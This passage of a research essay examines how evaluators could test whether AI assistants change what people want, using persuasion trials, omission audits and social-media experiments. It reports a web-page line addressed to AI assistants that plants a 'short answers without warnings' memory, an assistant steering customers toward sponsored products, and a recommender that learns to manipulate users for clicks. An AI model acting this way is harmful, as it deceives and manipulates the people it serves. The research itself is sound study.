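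The effects might instead wear off. If people lose a twentieth of the accumulated change between conversations, the total will level off at 0.4 points, where the loss (0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02) equals what the next conversation adds. A null result from one conversation is compatible with either outcome. The evaluator would have to know how far the effects add up and how quickly they fade to say anything about six months of use, and none of these trials measured both for a change in what people want.

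People form their deeper values over years, so even six months is a short time to study them. Schimpf and colleagues suggest that self-concordance may matter more for effort over months than for progress over two weeks. They also point out that people in every group chose their own goals, which left the coach little room to make those goals feel more personal. A coach might have more influence on a teenager who has no career goals yet.

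### What it means when an effect fades

Researchers in several of these studies contacted participants again. In the 2025 study of political persuasion, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 contest with debaters and other human persuaders, the researchers followed up in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported that the effect of a voice conversation on people's party preferences was 0.8 per cent a week later.

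The long follow-up suggests that most of the persuasive effect disappears quickly while a small part lasts. If the effect shrank by a steady 60 per cent a month, only about 1 per cent would remain after five months, but the researchers found about 15 per cent. The two studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough. Hackenburg and colleagues add that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as participants saying what researchers wanted to hear.

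An attitude may fade because people forget the claims that produced it. When a want fades, there is also the question of whether it had really changed. If Ruth cared more about security for an afternoon and then stopped, it would be more natural to say that the conversation had put security on her mind than that it had changed what she wanted. Kanwal and Tran distinguish momentary urges from long-term commitments, which would let an evaluator report a change in an urge without claiming a change in a commitment.

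Temporary changes can still have lasting results. In the 2026 contest, the AI also asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and they gave about 21 pence more than people who had a neutral chat. When the researchers offered a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, they detected no effect, but the charity would still have the first donation. Similarly, if Ruth loses interest in teaching for the two weeks before an application deadline, she will have to wait another year even if her interest returns.

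These follow-ups also measure what remains after the influence stops, whereas Ruth talks to her assistant several times a week, so an effect that would otherwise fade within a month might persist. But people may also get used to an AI system's habits and respond to them less. For example, participants in the companionship trial found the warmer versions less engaging over time.

### Whether short trials are still the best evidence

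There is a good case for relying mainly on short trials. Researchers can randomly assign tens of thousands of people, make sure they have the conversation, and change one feature of the AI at a time. This is how Hackenburg and colleagues found that supplying claims matters so much. In a six-month trial, people drop out, change jobs for unrelated reasons and use other chatbots. The model tested in a five-year trial might no longer be in use when the trial ends.

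Short trials can overestimate or underestimate the effects of long use. In the companionship trial, results from the first session alone would have greatly overestimated how much more engaging the warmer versions would seem a month later, and would have given no sign of the growing sadness when conversations ended. Most persuasion trials also pay people to listen to a model instructed to argue for one side. Hewitt and colleagues gave their chatbots no such instructions, but their conversations lasted only about ten minutes. Opinions about policies that people rarely think about are also probably easier to change than a wish that somebody has held for ten years.

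Short trials are the best evidence on whether AI can change attitudes, and they now show clearly that it can. They are weak evidence on whether it can change what people want, mainly because few of them measure wants and none exposes people to an influence for long. Longer trials are harder to run but feasible. In the companionship trial, 91 per cent of those who started talking to the chatbot stayed until the end of the month. Researchers could run a six-month trial of career advice, measure people's beliefs and priorities separately every few weeks, and question everyone again after a month without the assistant.

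| Study | Outcome measured | Baseline | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Attitudes to social issues | Ready-made arguments instead of AI suggestions | One writing task |
| Hackenburg and colleagues on political persuasion | Agreement with political statements | No persuasive conversation | Nine-minute chat, follow-up after one month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues on AI and human persuaders | Agreement with policies, and donations | Neutral chat, and human persuaders | Chat of 10 to 14 minutes, follow-up after about 4 to 10 months |
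| Hackenburg and colleagues on petitions | Signatures, donations and attitudes | Neutral chat | Seven-minute chat |
| Akbulut and colleagues on manipulation | Opinions, choices of investments and supplements, and use of bonus money | One-sided information cards | One chat of at least five exchanges |
| Schimpf and colleagues | Progress on goals, and self-concordance | Written questionnaire, and no help | 22-minute chat, follow-up after two weeks |
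| Nepal and colleagues | Commitment to career plans, and doubt | Written journal | Four days, follow-up after one month |
| Akbulut and colleagues on personalised advice | Closeness to the AI, and attitudes to taking advice | Version that knew nothing about the user | Five days |
| Kirk and colleagues | Liking, sadness when conversations ended, and intention to seek AI companionship | Colder versions of the same model | Four weeks |

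## How to test for options and questions that an AI system leaves out

Nearly all of those trials tested what an AI system said. In one version of Ruth's story, though, she gave up her plan because the assistant never mentioned the salaried route into teaching. A reviewer who read every conversation would find no false or pushy sentence. Cahyono (2026) makes the same point about safety advice in *Remembered as Brief*. An answer with the warning removed can still be true in every sentence, so a fact-checker will pass it.

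Polsby's objection to non-events applies here too, because every answer leaves out far more than it includes. When Ruth asked about retraining, the assistant didn't mention the salaried route, but it also didn't mention the navy or beekeeping. An evaluator needs a better reason for singling out the salaried route than her own opinion that people should hear about it.

People might want something different if the assistant had mentioned an option it left out. An experiment can test this, but only for a few options at a time, so the evaluator first needs a shortlist.

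### Comparing models, languages and countries

If nine out of ten assistants mention the salaried route and the tenth never does, the evaluator has some reason to expect the tenth to mention it, much as Crenson expected Gary to act on air pollution because East Chicago had.

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to politics in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*. They used descriptions of 2,371 political figures that 14 models had written in up to six languages. Another model listed the praise and accusations in each description, under headings such as war crimes and human rights. They counted an omission when at least 80 per cent of the models included a particular accusation and one did not. In English, GPT-4o left out a widely mentioned crime for 9 per cent of the 310 accused figures from one group of developed countries.

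The researchers also counted refusals, and found that a model that rarely refuses can still omit a lot. Baidu's model Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures, so a test that counted only refusals would have made it look fairly open, but it had one of the higher rates of omission.

This method treats the majority of models as the standard. Most of the models tested were Western, so a Russian or Chinese model might count as omitting something when its answer disagreed with the others. The models with high omission rates also tended to write shorter answers. The method cannot flag anything that all the models leave out.

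Refusals are easier to study because users can see them and ask elsewhere, but they also need a comparison. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), which used paired prompts about international conflicts, seven models fully refused between 0 and 22.2 per cent of the time. The model that refused most often refused only one version of the pair in 18 per cent of cases. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compares political requests with non-political ones of similar severity, so that general caution is not mistaken for political censorship. Its main test has only four Chinese and four American models. Eight models can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so even the most extreme result would have a one in 70 probability of arising by chance.

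A single answer is poor evidence that a system leaves something out. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, put 117 real shopping questions to several AI products three times each. On average, only about 18 per cent of the products named in two ChatGPT answers to the same question appeared in both, though this figure is somewhat too low because product names were inconsistent. If an assistant mentions the salaried route in one answer out of ten, there is a 35 per cent chance that ten answers will all omit it. With 30 answers, the chance falls to 4 per cent.

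A model may also be able to describe an option that it rarely mentions unprompted. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models open requests, such as one for a story about a well-known chemist. In ten attempts, the models produced between 1.9 and 4 different valid names on average, although deliberate probing could elicit many more. The evaluator should therefore ask Ruth's open question many times, then ask about the salaried route by name. If the assistant describes that route accurately, a lack of knowledge doesn't explain why it left the route out of earlier answers.

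### Comparing answers with lists that people make

Before looking at any answers, the evaluator could ask careers advisers and people who recently became teachers to list the routes they know. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives two measures for comparing such a list with a model's:

Coverage = items on both lists ÷ items on the people's list

Validity = items on both lists ÷ items on the model's list

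Suppose the people name ten routes and the assistant names eight, six of which are on their list. Coverage is 60 per cent and validity is 75 per cent. The four missing routes become the shortlist. The assistant's two extra routes may be invented, or they may be good ideas that nobody else had.

The paper warns that the result depends on who makes the list. Advisers who work for universities might forget a route that bypasses universities. Asking people like Ruth helps to answer Polsby, because the evaluator no longer decides alone what matters. But people like Ruth cannot list an option they have never heard of, so the evaluator needs both experts and people facing the choice.

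An ordinary web search can also serve as a rough standard. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) measured the variety of claims that models made on 155 topics. Variety had generally increased over time, but every model still offered less than a basic web search.

For elections, the Netherlands had a ready-made standard in Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two independent online tools that help people choose a party. *AP warns* (2025), a press release from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), reports a comparison of four chatbots with these tools before the October 2025 election. Whatever the user asked, one of the same two parties came top in more than 56 per cent of cases, and in more than 80 per cent for one chatbot. According to International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, the authority called the bias clear but not deliberate.

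This is good evidence about what the chatbots offered. A voter whose views matched a smaller party might have been directed to a different one. But a party that never ranks first may still appear lower in the answer, and the comparison did not test whether any voter came to want a different party. Survey figures in the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) suggest that exposure was limited, since only 17.2 per cent of people aged 18 to 34, and 5.9 per cent of those aged 55 and over, said they were likely to use AI for such advice.

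A list also makes automated checking easier. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested whether AI models could spot omissions in clinical notes. The models initially scored 0.5, which is chance, at distinguishing complete notes from incomplete ones, and three changes to the method raised the score only to 0.634. Explicitly telling the models to report omissions helped, but they still flagged only 25.6 per cent of the incomplete notes. Evaluators would probably get better results by asking an AI judge whether each listed route appears in a conversation than by asking whether anything is missing.

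### Comparing a system with itself

A company that offers an assistant usually adds its own instructions, search tools and filters to a model. If Ruth's employer had told the assistant not to discuss jobs elsewhere, the underlying model might mention the salaried route when the employer's version did not. Comparing the two versions requires no outside list and helps show who is responsible for the omission.

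Outside researchers have difficulty isolating the effect of a deployer's filters or instructions. Noels and colleagues found that Gemini refused more often with its default safety filters than with most of them turned off. But the two sets of answers came from different versions of Gemini, so the filters may not explain the whole gap. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same questions to ChatGPT's public website and to the version that software developers use. The sources shown by the two overlapped by only 12 per cent on average. Much of that difference could be ordinary variation, because the website's own sources overlapped by only 26 per cent when the researchers repeated a question. They also could not verify which model the website was using. A deployer could measure the effect of an instruction much better by removing it and keeping everything else the same.

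Evaluators can also vary the information a system has about the user. Cahyono tested five models on 100 everyday decisions, each with two or three facts that a good answer should include. In one, somebody with an attached garage asks where to put a generator out of the rain. Only the assistant's stored information about the user varied between conditions. A note that the user "prefers short, simple answers" raised the share of answers that missed an important fact from 16 to 64 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4 to 14 per cent for Claude Haiku 5.5. Depending on the model, 78 to 96 per cent of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing.

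Twenty of the decisions depended on the user's own priorities, such as whether to take a train or a plane. With neutral memory, the models almost never picked an option without explaining the trade-off. With the note about short answers, Gemini did this in 38 per cent of cases. The effect was larger when the note came from a web page the user asked the assistant to summarise. One visible line on the page, addressed to AI assistants, led two models to record that the user wanted very short answers without warnings. Those models then chose for the user in 80 and 95 per cent of cases.

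These matched pairs show convincingly that the note caused the omissions. They are weaker evidence that the omissions mattered, because no real user read the answers, and because one AI model wrote the list of important facts, another checked it, and Cahyono was the only human reviewer.

The choice of judge can also affect results greatly. *IatroBench* (2026) asked models medical questions as if from a layperson or a physician. When Claude Opus graded its own answers, its score for harmful omissions was 0.65 points worse for laypeople than for physicians. An independent judge found a gap of 0.06 points.

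### Sources and products that models favour

An assistant that searches the web has to leave out most of what it finds. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested whether a source's name affects what a model passes on. They showed 12 models pairs of news stories with the same meaning, labelled with different outlets, and asked which had higher journalistic standards. Several models consistently favoured certain outlets. The researchers call this a latent source preference, because it appears in a model's choices even when nothing in the content justifies it.

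The researchers then took real coverage of 3,855 events and had models choose between a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article. Swapping the outlets' names changed which articles the models picked, and telling them not to be biased made little difference. Some preferences were sensible. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 per cent of the time when its name was attached to a health paper, but 19 per cent when it was attached to a computer vision paper. Models' answers to direct questions about sources often differed from their choices, so an evaluator should test the choices themselves.

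Most of these models were small or are now old, so the outlets they favoured may no longer matter. But the label-swapping design would work on any model, and it could show whether Ruth's assistant was ignoring the government page that describes the salaried route.

Shopping audits have found similar patterns. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) asked three models 2,070 questions written for different kinds of customer, including people who cared most about price or the environment. On average, each model's favourite in a category appeared among its top five suggestions in 70 to 76 per cent of answers. The researchers also compared the suggestions with outside data. Gemini's ten most frequent suggestions for a weekend away were all American cities, while none of the ten cities most visited by international travellers is in the United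 States. International visits are a questionable standard here, since most people don't travel overseas for a weekend. The comparison of suggested running shoes with worldwide sales is more persuasive.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), AI shopping agents never chose some brands of stapler. An update to one Gemini model substantially changed which products the model bought, so an audit of omissions may be out of date after the next release.

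### Questions that an assistant never asks

An assistant can also leave out a question. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, describes two simulated customers choosing between two pairs of headphones. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. Both answer "comfort", so it recommends the more comfortable pair to both. But one of them cares most about a third feature, which the assistant never asked about and on which the other pair is much better. The two conversations are identical, so nobody could tell from them which customer got the wrong headphones.

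Li told an assistant to ask only about a sponsored product's strengths, and the share of simulated customers who ended up with that product rose from 40 to 70 per cent. A milder instruction, which mentioned the sponsorship but told the assistant to stay helpful, had no effect. An AI judge reviewed 20 of the one-sided conversations and rated all of them consistent with the customer's answers. When asked separately, it found that none of the 20 covered the main trade-off.

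The simulated customers had fixed wants, which the questions could hide but not change. Real people's wants may change. If the assistant asks Ruth every week about pay and pensions but never about useful work, she may think less about usefulness and come to care less about it. An evaluator could test this by adding a question about useful work for a random half of users.

### Putting the option back

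None of these audits tested whether an omission changed what people wanted. The closest evidence is a study of promotion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were secretly sponsored. Of the people who used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4 per cent chose one, compared with 61.2 per cent of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote them. When the chatbot only listed the sponsored books first, 26.8 per cent chose one, which was not significantly more than with the search page.

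Everyone could then swap their book for a dollar. People the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as the others did, and most of those who kept them still did after learning which books were sponsored. They seem to have wanted the books, though they may just have discovered one that suited their existing tastes. The experiment did not test omission, because the other books were still in the catalogue.

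An evaluator could test omission directly by adding the missing option for some users. Suppose 4,000 people who hope to change jobs use Ruth's assistant for six months. For a random half, it mentions the salaried route into teaching in one neutral sentence whenever they ask about retraining. In July, the evaluator asks everyone whether they want to become a teacher, then tells both groups about the route and asks again a month later.

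| Share who want to become a teacher | Usual assistant | Assistant that mentions the route | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, before the evaluator tells everyone | 20% | 29% | 9 points |
| August, after she has told everyone | 26% | 29% | 3 points |

The July gap of nine points is well outside the margin of error of about 2.7 points, so leaving out the route reduced the number of people who wanted to teach. Six of the nine points disappear once everyone knows about the route. The people who account for those six points resemble Ruth in the version where she would apply as soon as a friend told her. They didn't know about the option, and what they wanted from a job had probably not changed.

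The remaining three-point gap is harder to interpret. The margin of error in August is about 2.8 points, so the gap may be close to zero. If it is real, some people may have decided that teaching was out of reach and stopped caring about it. Others may need more than a month to consider a new idea. The evaluator could ask both groups how much pay they would give up for more useful work, which would help to show whether their priorities had changed.

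Mentioning an option may also make it sound like a recommendation. To test for this, the evaluator could have a third group hear about a salaried route into surveying, which hardly anyone on the advisers' panel thought important. If the wish to become a surveyor rose by only one point, the mention alone probably wouldn't explain the nine-point rise for teaching.

This design gives Polsby much of what he asked for, because the evaluator can turn out to be wrong. If the two groups had given the same answers in July, she would have no evidence that the omission affected what these users wanted, even if she felt strongly that they should know about the route. But the trial could easily miss an option that matters to very few people. If only one user in 200 would take it up, the two groups would differ by only half a percentage point.

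A developer could run a far larger version. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes an experiment in which Netflix randomly showed some kinds of title more often and others less often to eight groups of about a million users each for five weeks. With groups of that size, a difference of half a point would be easy to detect. But the developer would probably have to count applications or clicks, because it could hardly ask millions of people what they want.

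## When everyone uses similar systems

A developer's experiment, however large, can detect only influence that reaches one group and not the other. If several companies' assistants push people the same way, or if users pass on their new wants to friends who have never used an assistant, both groups change, and the gap between them shrinks or disappears.

### How both groups can change together

Suppose people who hope to change jobs can choose between two popular assistants, A and B, that both treat a secure salary as the mark of a sensible life. Using either one lowers the average strength of their wish to change jobs from 5 to 4, and using both lowers it no further.

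| Assistants people can use | Average wish to change jobs in July |
|---|---|
| A and B | 4 |
| Only A | 4 |
| Only B | 4 |
| Neither | 5 |

An evaluator who withdraws assistant A finds no difference, because people still have assistant B. She also finds none if she replaces A with B. The effect is overdetermined, and each company has what Lukes called operative power. To detect that power, she would have to add a group with neither assistant, whose average would be a point higher.

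Real assistants may be similar in this way. Among the six models that Hewitt and colleagues tested, effects on people's opinions differed significantly on only one of the 12 topics, US emissions targets (p = 0.01). With 12 tests, there is about an 11 per cent chance of getting at least one result that strong by luck. Participants did rate the models differently, for example finding DeepSeek's model accurate and enjoyable and scoring GPT-5 lower on most counts. Only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the researchers could have missed moderate differences in influence.

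A different problem arises when users influence the control group through conversation. Suppose an assistant lowers its users' wish to change jobs by one point, from 5 to 4, and the evaluator gives it to a random half of the staff in each office. The users talk about pensions over lunch, and their colleagues in the control group fall from 5 to 4.6. The gap between the groups is then 0.6 points, which understates the one-point effect on users. The evaluator would also miss the 0.4-point effect on colleagues who never used the assistant.

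If the change is slow and affects everyone, an evaluator may have no unaffected group to use for comparison. Suppose the average wish was 7 before these assistants existed, and has since fallen by 0.2 points a year among users and non-users alike, because employers, schools and newspapers now write with AI models too. After five years, an evaluator recruits a group of users and a group of non-users. Both average 6 in January and 5.9 in July, so she sees no difference between them and finds no effect. She could detect the one-point fall only with a survey from before it began, and even that would not show that AI caused it.

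### What happens when people leave a platform or switch feeds

Social media researchers have faced the same difficulties, because most of the people they could recruit had used the platforms for years. They have usually dealt with this by taking away the platform or part of it.

*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment of this kind, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid a random 27 per cent $150 to stay off their platform for the six weeks before the election, and paid the rest $25 to stay off for one week. People who left Facebook became worse at telling real news events from invented ones, and people who left either platform took less part in politics, mainly online. But leaving had almost no effect on polarisation. For views on political issues, the researchers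 could rule out a change of more than 0.04 standard deviations, whereas the earlier experiment, before the 2018 election, had found a reduction of 0.10.

People who left Instagram spent more time on other social apps, and the increase was more than half the time the control group spent on Instagram. The experiment was therefore partly like withdrawing assistant A while leaving people with B. Allcott and colleagues also warn that removing a platform from everyone could change how people get information and what the media cover, while removing it from a few volunteers would not.

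One change lasted into the weeks after the payments ended, when people who had stayed off for longer spent 23 per cent less time on Facebook, or 15 per cent less on Instagram, than the control group. They may have come to want the platforms less or just lost the habit.

Another experiment during the 2020 election kept people on Facebook and Instagram but changed what they saw. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feed with one that showed the newest posts first. People spent much less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of posts, but their polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly over three months. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists companion studies with similar results, including one on reshared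 posts.

These experiments tested what happens when established users lose the algorithm, which may differ from what happened when they first got it. The results therefore don't rule out that feeds influence opinions.

In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of switching the algorithm on and off. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a newest-first feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter had already been using the newest-first feed, so the assignment switched the algorithm on for some people, switched it off for others, and left the rest with the feed they had. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Positive numbers in the first two rows mean more conservative views.

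| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Views on policies and current news | 0.12 | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |

Switching the algorithm on made people's views more conservative, but switching it off did not make them less so. If switching it off had fully undone the effect, the right-hand figure in the first row would have been about −0.12, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out that value.

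The researchers attribute this to people continuing to follow accounts they had found through the algorithm. Those who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists. When the researchers checked what these people would see on a newest-first feed, they found 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than in the feeds of people who had never switched. This comparison used a small part of the sample, but it shows how an algorithm could keep influencing people after they turn it off.

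However, the two columns of the table cover different groups of people. Those who had chosen the newest-first feed were older and better educated on average, and more of them used X for hard news. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for such differences, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that the groups may also have differed in unmeasured ways, such as in their desire for control. A better test would switch the algorithm on for people who had never used it, then switch it off for a random half of them.

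AI assistants could have similarly lasting effects. While Ruth was using hers, she might have joined a forum about pensions and lost touch with friends who teach. Giving up the assistant would not undo either change.

The experiment on X also measured something fairly close to a want by asking people to rank policy areas by priority, though someone might move crime up her list because she now believes there is more of it. Party loyalty did not change, and the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift than an experiment of several weeks. Feelings towards the other party can change faster. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), researchers changed these feelings among 1,256 X users in ten days by showing them more or fewer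 hostile partisan posts.

Experiments on individuals can also miss changes in how a whole debate is organised. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) models how Italian Twitter users shared posts by politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022, then simulates giving everyone a newest-first feed. In every month of the simulation, users spread their attention over more sources, and the audiences of different political camps overlapped more. Asking individuals about their attitudes would not reveal that overlap. But the model assumes that politicians and outlets would post the same things under the new feed, when they would probably post differently. It also reproduced the real month-to-month changes in overlap only moderately well (a correlation of 0.61).

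### Designs that cover whole populations

To measure how far influence spreads between people, an evaluator can assign whole towns instead of individuals. She could offer the assistant to nobody in some towns and to half the people in others. If non-users in the towns with the assistant fell to 4.6 while people in the towns without it stayed at 5, the difference would measure the influence that the office trial missed.

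People in the same town tend to resemble each other, however, so 4,000 people in 40 towns provide less information than 4,000 unrelated people. If just 2 per cent of the variation in ratings lies between towns, the margin of error rises from about 0.12 points to 0.21. Assigning the assistant by workplace or circle of friends may limit the spread of its influence better, since many people talk mostly to friends who live elsewhere. But people in towns without the assistant will still read articles that others wrote with it.

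A developer that launches a product in stages can compare people who have it with people who don't yet, without keeping it from anyone for long. Suppose an assistant reaches northern towns in January and southern towns in July. Between those dates, the average wish to change jobs falls from 6.0 to 5.5 in the north and from 6.2 to 6.0 in the south. The north fell by 0.3 points more, so the estimated effect of the assistant is a 0.3-point fall. This assumes that without the assistant the north would have changed as much as the south, which is more likely if the developer picks the order at random than if it starts where demand is highest. The comparison ends in July, when the south gets the assistant, so it can't measure changes that take years.

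Bans allow the same kind of comparison in reverse. On 31 March 2023, the Italian authorities banned ChatGPT over data privacy, and OpenAI blocked access from Italy. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares Italian software developers with French and Portuguese ones before, during and after the ban, and separately estimates the effects of imposing and lifting it. Anyone evaluating how AI systems shape wants should also estimate these effects separately, because the experiment on X suggests that losing a system and getting one can have unequal effects.

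The Italian ban didn't cut off all AI, though. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) points out that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, still worked. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that output fell sizeably after the ban, but only briefly, because people found ways around the block. These studies looked at people's work and their efforts to evade the ban, not at their wants. To learn about wants from the next ban, an evaluator would need a survey already running when it began. Outages are even less useful, because they usually last only hours and a want that took months to form is unlikely to fade that quickly.

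A developer could instead keep a random group of users on a different version for years. Twitter did this with nearly two million daily active accounts, which it left on a newest-first feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used this group for comparison and found that Twitter's algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. The company behind Ruth's assistant could give some new users a version that does not praise secure salaries, and after three years compare what they want with what other users want. The comparison would still miss any influence that reached both groups through friends or rival assistants.

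When a change has reached everyone, researchers can only use the past as a baseline. They can follow people whose wants they recorded before those people used AI, or ask today's 20-year-olds the questions from an old survey of 20-year-olds. Either method would reveal the lost point in the example of slow decline, but many other things change in five years, so AI might not be the cause. The evidence for AI's role would be stronger if the wish to change jobs had fallen first in the occupations that adopted assistants first, while wants that the assistants do not discourage had stayed the same. All of these comparisons require someone to have asked about the relevant wants before assistants became common.

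It would also help to know which assistants run on the same underlying model, because ten products that share a model may have much the same influence. In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues argue that studies of single models and uses can overlook larger shifts in power. They propose an index to track how much power developers and other groups have over AI. The index is still a concept and would not measure what people want, but the records it would require might show an evaluator where to expect overdetermination.

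### Whether AI makes people's pursuits more alike

An assistant could broaden each person's ideas while narrowing those of the group. Suppose ten people are each considering two careers, with no overlap, for a total of 20. After talking to the same assistant, they are all considering the same three. An evaluator who averaged the number of careers per person would report that the assistant had broadened people's ideas.

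Something similar may have happened in science. Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences for *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026). Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not. To compare the range of topics, they represented each paper as a point, with papers on similar topics close together, and measured how far batches of papers spread out. The spread was typically 4.63 per cent smaller for batches of papers that used AI than for batches of other papers.

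Hao and colleagues describe this as AI shrinking the range of topics scientists study. But they compared papers that used AI with papers that did not, rather than science before and after AI. AI papers made up only 0.75 per cent of the total, so they can hardly have narrowed science as a whole unless they also drew other scientists to the same topics. The researchers found that AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data, and acknowledge that they cannot fully establish causation. Most of the AI papers used techniques that predate today's chatbots. And a scientist may work on a topic because AI makes it quicker to study, while still caring more about another.

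Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found a shift in the other direction. In July 2021, biologists suddenly gained access to hundreds of thousands of protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold. Basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown then rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on proteins with a known structure. In this case, AI supplied missing data and moved researchers towards less-studied proteins. The chatbots that Hewitt and colleagues tested also did not make people's opinions more alike. So there is evidence of narrowing in some settings, but not enough to say that AI generally makes people's pursuits more alike.

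### When the culture itself changes

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could change a whole culture. They treat culture as ideas, practices and values that compete to spread. Until now, all of these have needed people to adopt them and pass them on. A useful recipe or a good way of settling disputes often spread because it helped the people who used it, while a practice that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. Harmful ideas could still spread, but their dependence on people limited the damage.

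AI models can now write, select and pass on ideas too, so an idea might spread because models reproduce it easily, whether or not it benefits people. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories and social media posts about Sydney went into the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. AI could also produce new ideas faster than people learn to resist the harmful ones. And as more social and cultural life depends on AI, avoiding it gets harder, so fewer non-users would be left to form a control group.

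Kulveit and colleagues add that culture shapes what people want as well as reflecting it. If films, job adverts and advice from friends all came to present security as the point of work, Ruth could lose interest in teaching without ever discussing it with an assistant.

This is a good reason to look for changes that trials of single products would miss, but it is weak evidence that such changes are happening. The paper explains how AI could change a culture but doesn't measure how fast or how far it has done so. Its own example partly counts against it, since companies now usually adjust their models to stop Sydney from emerging, which suggests people can still reject ideas that models reproduce easily. People also still choose much of what they read and watch. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that something can appeal to people and still harm them, but this was already true of gambling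 and tabloid newspapers. They themselves say it would not obviously be bad if AI made most culture, as long as the culture was still for people.

Their argument also has trouble with the baseline. If people's wants come largely from their culture, wants from a new culture are not worse merely because a culture produced them. Kulveit and colleagues answer that we can still judge how a culture affects human welfare. But that means asking what is good for people instead of what they would have wanted, and Lukes's critics thought the observer would end up imposing his own view of what is good for them.

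Merelman would also object that nothing could refute the theory. A researcher could answer him with predictions that might fail. For example, she could predict that ideas which models reproduce easily will become more common even when people like them less in blind comparisons, and that people who read little AI-written material will adopt those ideas later than others. If neither happened, she would have reason to doubt the theory.

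## Testing the system instead of its users

If a change in what people want has reached everyone, an evaluator may find no unaffected people to compare users with. She can still examine the AI system itself. If an assistant tends to steer people towards particular wants, that tendency should appear in what it writes, whoever is reading.

She could start by writing matched messages, 500 from people who want to leave a secure job for more useful work and 500 from people who want to do the reverse, with the same ages, savings and doubts in both sets. Suppose Ruth's assistant raises objections to 60 per cent of the first plans and 20 per cent of the second. Some of that difference may be sensible, since giving up a secure job is a bigger risk. The rest would suggest that the assistant favours security. She could run this test in a day without recruiting anyone, but it would not show whether any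 user had come to care more about security as a result.

### How training can reward changing the user

A lean like this could be an accident, or training could have rewarded it. Many AI systems learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and training makes the ones that raised its score more likely. The score might count clicks or thumbs-up ratings. If the score adds up results over a long period, a system can raise it by giving users what they want, or by changing users so that they are easier to satisfy.

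In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a recommender that showed each user 30 political posts from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10 per cent chance of clicking any other. The researchers also built in a rule, loosely based on studies of social media, that posts from the opposing side make users prefer their own side more strongly.

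A recommender trained only to get the next click would always show this user left-wing posts, and would get about 12 clicks from 30 posts. If a recommender instead showed her ten right-wing posts first, and these raised her chance of clicking a left-wing post to 70 per cent, it would get about one click from those ten and 14 from the 20 left-wing posts that followed, or 15 in all. The trained recommender learned this kind of strategy for every type of user except the centrist. It inferred which side the user was on, showed her posts from the other side, which annoyed her and strengthened her views, and then got more clicks on posts from her own side.

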